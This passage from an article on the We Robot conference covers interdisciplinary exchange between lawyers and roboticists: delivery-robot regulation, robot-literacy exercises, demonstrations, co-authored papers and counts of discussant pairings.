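| They may have contact only with the intended recipient, and may not use facial recognition | The robot needs some other way to identify the recipient |
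| They must move away from assistive devices | The robot has to be able to tell what an assistive device is |
| They must make their presence known with sound | The city has to decide how much noise people should put up with |
| They must have a permit | The price determines who can afford to run them |

Grimm pointed out that every new capability has a drawback. To move out of the way of a wheelchair or stroller, a robot needs sensors that collect more data, which may put people's privacy at risk. Grimm suggested simplifying the task instead of making the robot "smarter". Apple-picking robots, for example, work much better when growers have pruned the trees for them. Grimm called this making a "tunnel" for the robot. Lawmakers applying this idea would have to decide how far to change a street to suit robots, as well as what robots may do there.

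### The purple shirt and the croissant

Jason Millar and AJung Moon took over the human robot exercise in 2025, in an hour-long session called "Robots 101". Millar is a philosopher who used to design telecommunications and aerospace electronics. Six people played the robot, with one as the brain, four as sensors and one as a color sensor. Millar and Moon ordered it to find a purple shirt. The sensors could detect things only as far as their outstretched fingertips and had very little information to pass on. net.wars reported that the exercise quickly showed robot programming wasn't getting any easier.

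Moon also told participants about a student whose robot kept missing a croissant by 30 centimeters. The sensor was slow, so the robot acted on old information and moved half a second too early. The student had to add a pause before the robot could pick up the croissant. Policymakers never hear about small engineering decisions like this, but such a pause could matter a great deal if the robot were moving toward a person.

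At least some lawyers have absorbed these lessons. At the 2023 meeting, Hartzog recalled coming to the first We Robot believing that "Robots are magic" and then hearing Smart describe them as "really fancy hammers". But the organizers have described the workshop day as optional, so people can attend every paper session without seeing such a demonstration. The workshop program for We Robot in Berlin included an hour on "Robot Literacy", led by Gizem Gültekin-Várkonyi of the University of Szeged. The program doesn't describe the exercises, and Smart, Grimm, Moon and Millar were not on the list of speakers.

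### Bring your robot

People who demonstrate a robot have always been free to present it themselves. In the 2016 call, the organizers asked designers and builders to show their latest work or describe legal problems they had run into, and added, "Bring your robot if you can!"

An early example shows why this could be useful to the builder. In 2013 Ian Danforth brought a small household robot to Stanford and gave a talk about robotic companions. The audience asked about robot rights and what happens to the data such robots collect. Danforth wanted to protect people's privacy, for instance by encrypting video and audio, but hoped non-developers were thinking about it more deeply. They could help him "be a radical innovator" and "not get sued", Robohub reported.

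Demonstrations were a large part of the main program at that time. In 2016, We Robot gave 75 minutes to Aldebaran, the SoftBank company that made Pepper, and 90 minutes to OpenROV, which made low-cost underwater robots. Papers with their own session had at most 75 minutes. In 2018, We Robot scheduled four half-hour "demo breakouts" on the Saturday morning, in two blocks, one before and one after a paper session. There was also time for demonstrations at lunch on both days, but the program doesn't list the robots.

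More recent examples took place outside the main sessions. Before the 2023 meeting, some attendees visited the robot maker Boston Dynamics and saw its humanoid robot Atlas do gymnastics. Grossman thought it was cute but wondered whether it was useful. In 2025, engineering students from the University of Windsor showed their Mars rover in the law school over lunch, according to Windsor Law's program.

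The Berlin hosts, the Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS), wrote in *The WeRobot will come to Berlin* that demos and visits to research institutions would let participants experiment with robots and talk to their developers. The call for papers also invited proposals for demonstrations, but We Robot's main program had no slot for one. The workshop program included a two-hour visit to a robot lab at a Berlin technical university on the afternoon before the conference. An earlier schedule on We Robot's ticket page listed a tour of the city's technology museum instead.

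Demonstrations therefore seem to have moved out of the main program since 2018, though the years in between may not fit this pattern. The University of Miami's *From Robot Companions to Robot Rights to Smart Farming* (2021) still advertised technological demonstrations alongside the papers at that year's online meeting. The change matters because a demonstration held over lunch gets less attention than one in the main program.

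### Writing with lawyers

Engineers also write papers for the conference, sometimes with lawyers. For the 2021 meeting, Grimm and Kristen Thomasen, a law professor, wrote *On the Practicalities of Robots in Public Spaces*, which addresses the problem of delivery robots. They started with two extremes: the ideal regulation, written without thinking about how to build the robot, and the best robot design, made without thinking about regulation. They then adjusted each in light of the other, looking for the strongest rules that would still leave a viable product.

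Sometimes no such rules exist, because even the minimum realistic regulation requires something a robot can't do by itself. Grimm and Thomasen saw this gap as a useful subject for research in both fields. They also asked what should happen when a sensor is unreliable. The robot might stop as a precaution, or it might break the law. If it breaks the law, someone has to work out whether the cause was a faulty part or a deliberate choice by the designer.

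Their paper was on a 90-minute panel about field robotics, meaning robots that work outdoors in places such as farms and oceans. According to We Robot, the other papers were on robots in the ocean and on smart farming in East Africa. Engineers had a larger part than in most sessions, because one, Edward Tunstel, moderated the panel and another co-wrote one of the papers.

Three of the sixteen papers in 2018 had engineers or computer scientists writing with people from law or policy:

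- Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wrote with Jesse Woo and Jan Whittington about regulating robots in cities.
- Calo and four co-authors, including the computer security researcher Tadayoshi Kohno, asked whether tricking a robot counts as hacking.
- Froomkin and Kerr worked with the computer scientist Joëlle Pineau on what could happen when AI diagnoses patients better than doctors.

The third paper depended on both fields. Liability law could push hospitals to rely on machine learning once it outperforms doctors. If doctors then lost their skills, medical knowledge could stop advancing, because it was unclear where the machines would get new approaches, according to net.wars' *Deception* (2018).

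### Who discusses whose paper?

Lawyers and engineers can discuss each other's papers. In 2016 Kerr, a law professor, discussed "What do We Really Know About Robots and the Law?", a paper by Smart, an engineer, in the last session of the conference. None of the ten discussants that year was primarily a roboticist, although Smart had written or co-written two of the papers and Moon another.

In 2018, Laurel Riek was the discussant for a paper by the policy researcher Aaron Mannes on how to explain the risks of robots to the public. Mannes argued that a few dramatic accidents can destroy trust in a technology even if they are rare. Riek was well placed to judge how this applied to robots because she had worked for eight years as an AI engineer and roboticist at the research organization MITRE, according to Open Roboethics. Grossman's column covers the paper but not Riek's response.

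In Berlin, Calo discussed a paper by four computing researchers at Brown University. They compared robots that households own, robots that companies rent out, and robots that people share through places such as libraries. The choice affects the engineering as well as the law. CNTR explained that a privately owned robot has plenty of time to adapt to its user, while a borrowed one may have a single task and little time to learn.

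The table shows how common such pairings were at three meetings. It classifies people by their main work at the time, based on biographies and affiliations. "Engineers" includes roboticists and computer scientists, but not lawyers with technical degrees. A pairing crosses fields if an engineer discusses a paper written only by non-engineers, or if a non-engineer discusses a paper written only by engineers.

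| Meeting | Discussants | Engineers among them | Papers | Pairings across fields | Papers by engineers with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11 | 1 (Riek) | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 10 | 1 (Moon) | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| 2026 | 8 | 1 (Moon) | 15 | 1 | 1 |

Only two of the 45 papers, Mannes's and the Brown researchers', clearly paired authors with a discussant from another field. Non-engineers also discussed all five papers that engineers had written with others, so a more generous count is seven. Neither count includes Moon's 2026 session with Ota and Yamamoto, which is hard to classify because the two writers drew on their experience of living and working with robots and the program doesn't give their fields.

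The number of engineers also depends on the definition. Ashkan Soltani, a discussant in 2018, is a technologist who specializes in privacy, and Sarita Schoenebeck, a discussant in 2025, studies how people use computers. Counting both as engineers would raise the total from three to five of the 29 places. Either way, We Robot pairs lawyers with engineers only occasionally.

Roboticists may have served as discussants more often in Seattle in 2015. At least two of the eight discussants listed in the Tech Policy Lab's *Watch We Robot 2015* (2015) were roboticists. Ken Goldberg discussed Darling's paper on treating robots as if they were alive, and Riek discussed one on the law and ethics of telepresence robots, which let a person be present somewhere else. The Tech Policy Lab brings together the University of Washington's law school and computer science department, which may have made roboticists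 easier to find.

The organizers may also have looked for an engineer when a paper needed one. In 2019 Karen Levy and two co-authors wrote about the privacy of farm data. Froomkin (2019), in *We Robot Preliminary Program, Update 1*, lists their discussant as George Kantor, apparently the Carnegie Mellon roboticist of that name who works on agriculture.

An engineer's comments can be useful to lawyers even when the paper is by other engineers. In 2025 Moon discussed an Oregon State paper on expressive robots and how the public sees them. Co-author Adeline Schneider had found that white men tended to worry more about damage to a delivery robot, while other people tended to worry more about communication, data, safety and security. Moon used the word "incops", short for "incidentally co-present", for people who share a space with a robot without choosing to use it. Companies usually design delivery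 robots for their direct users, so lawmakers may have to protect everyone else on the sidewalk.
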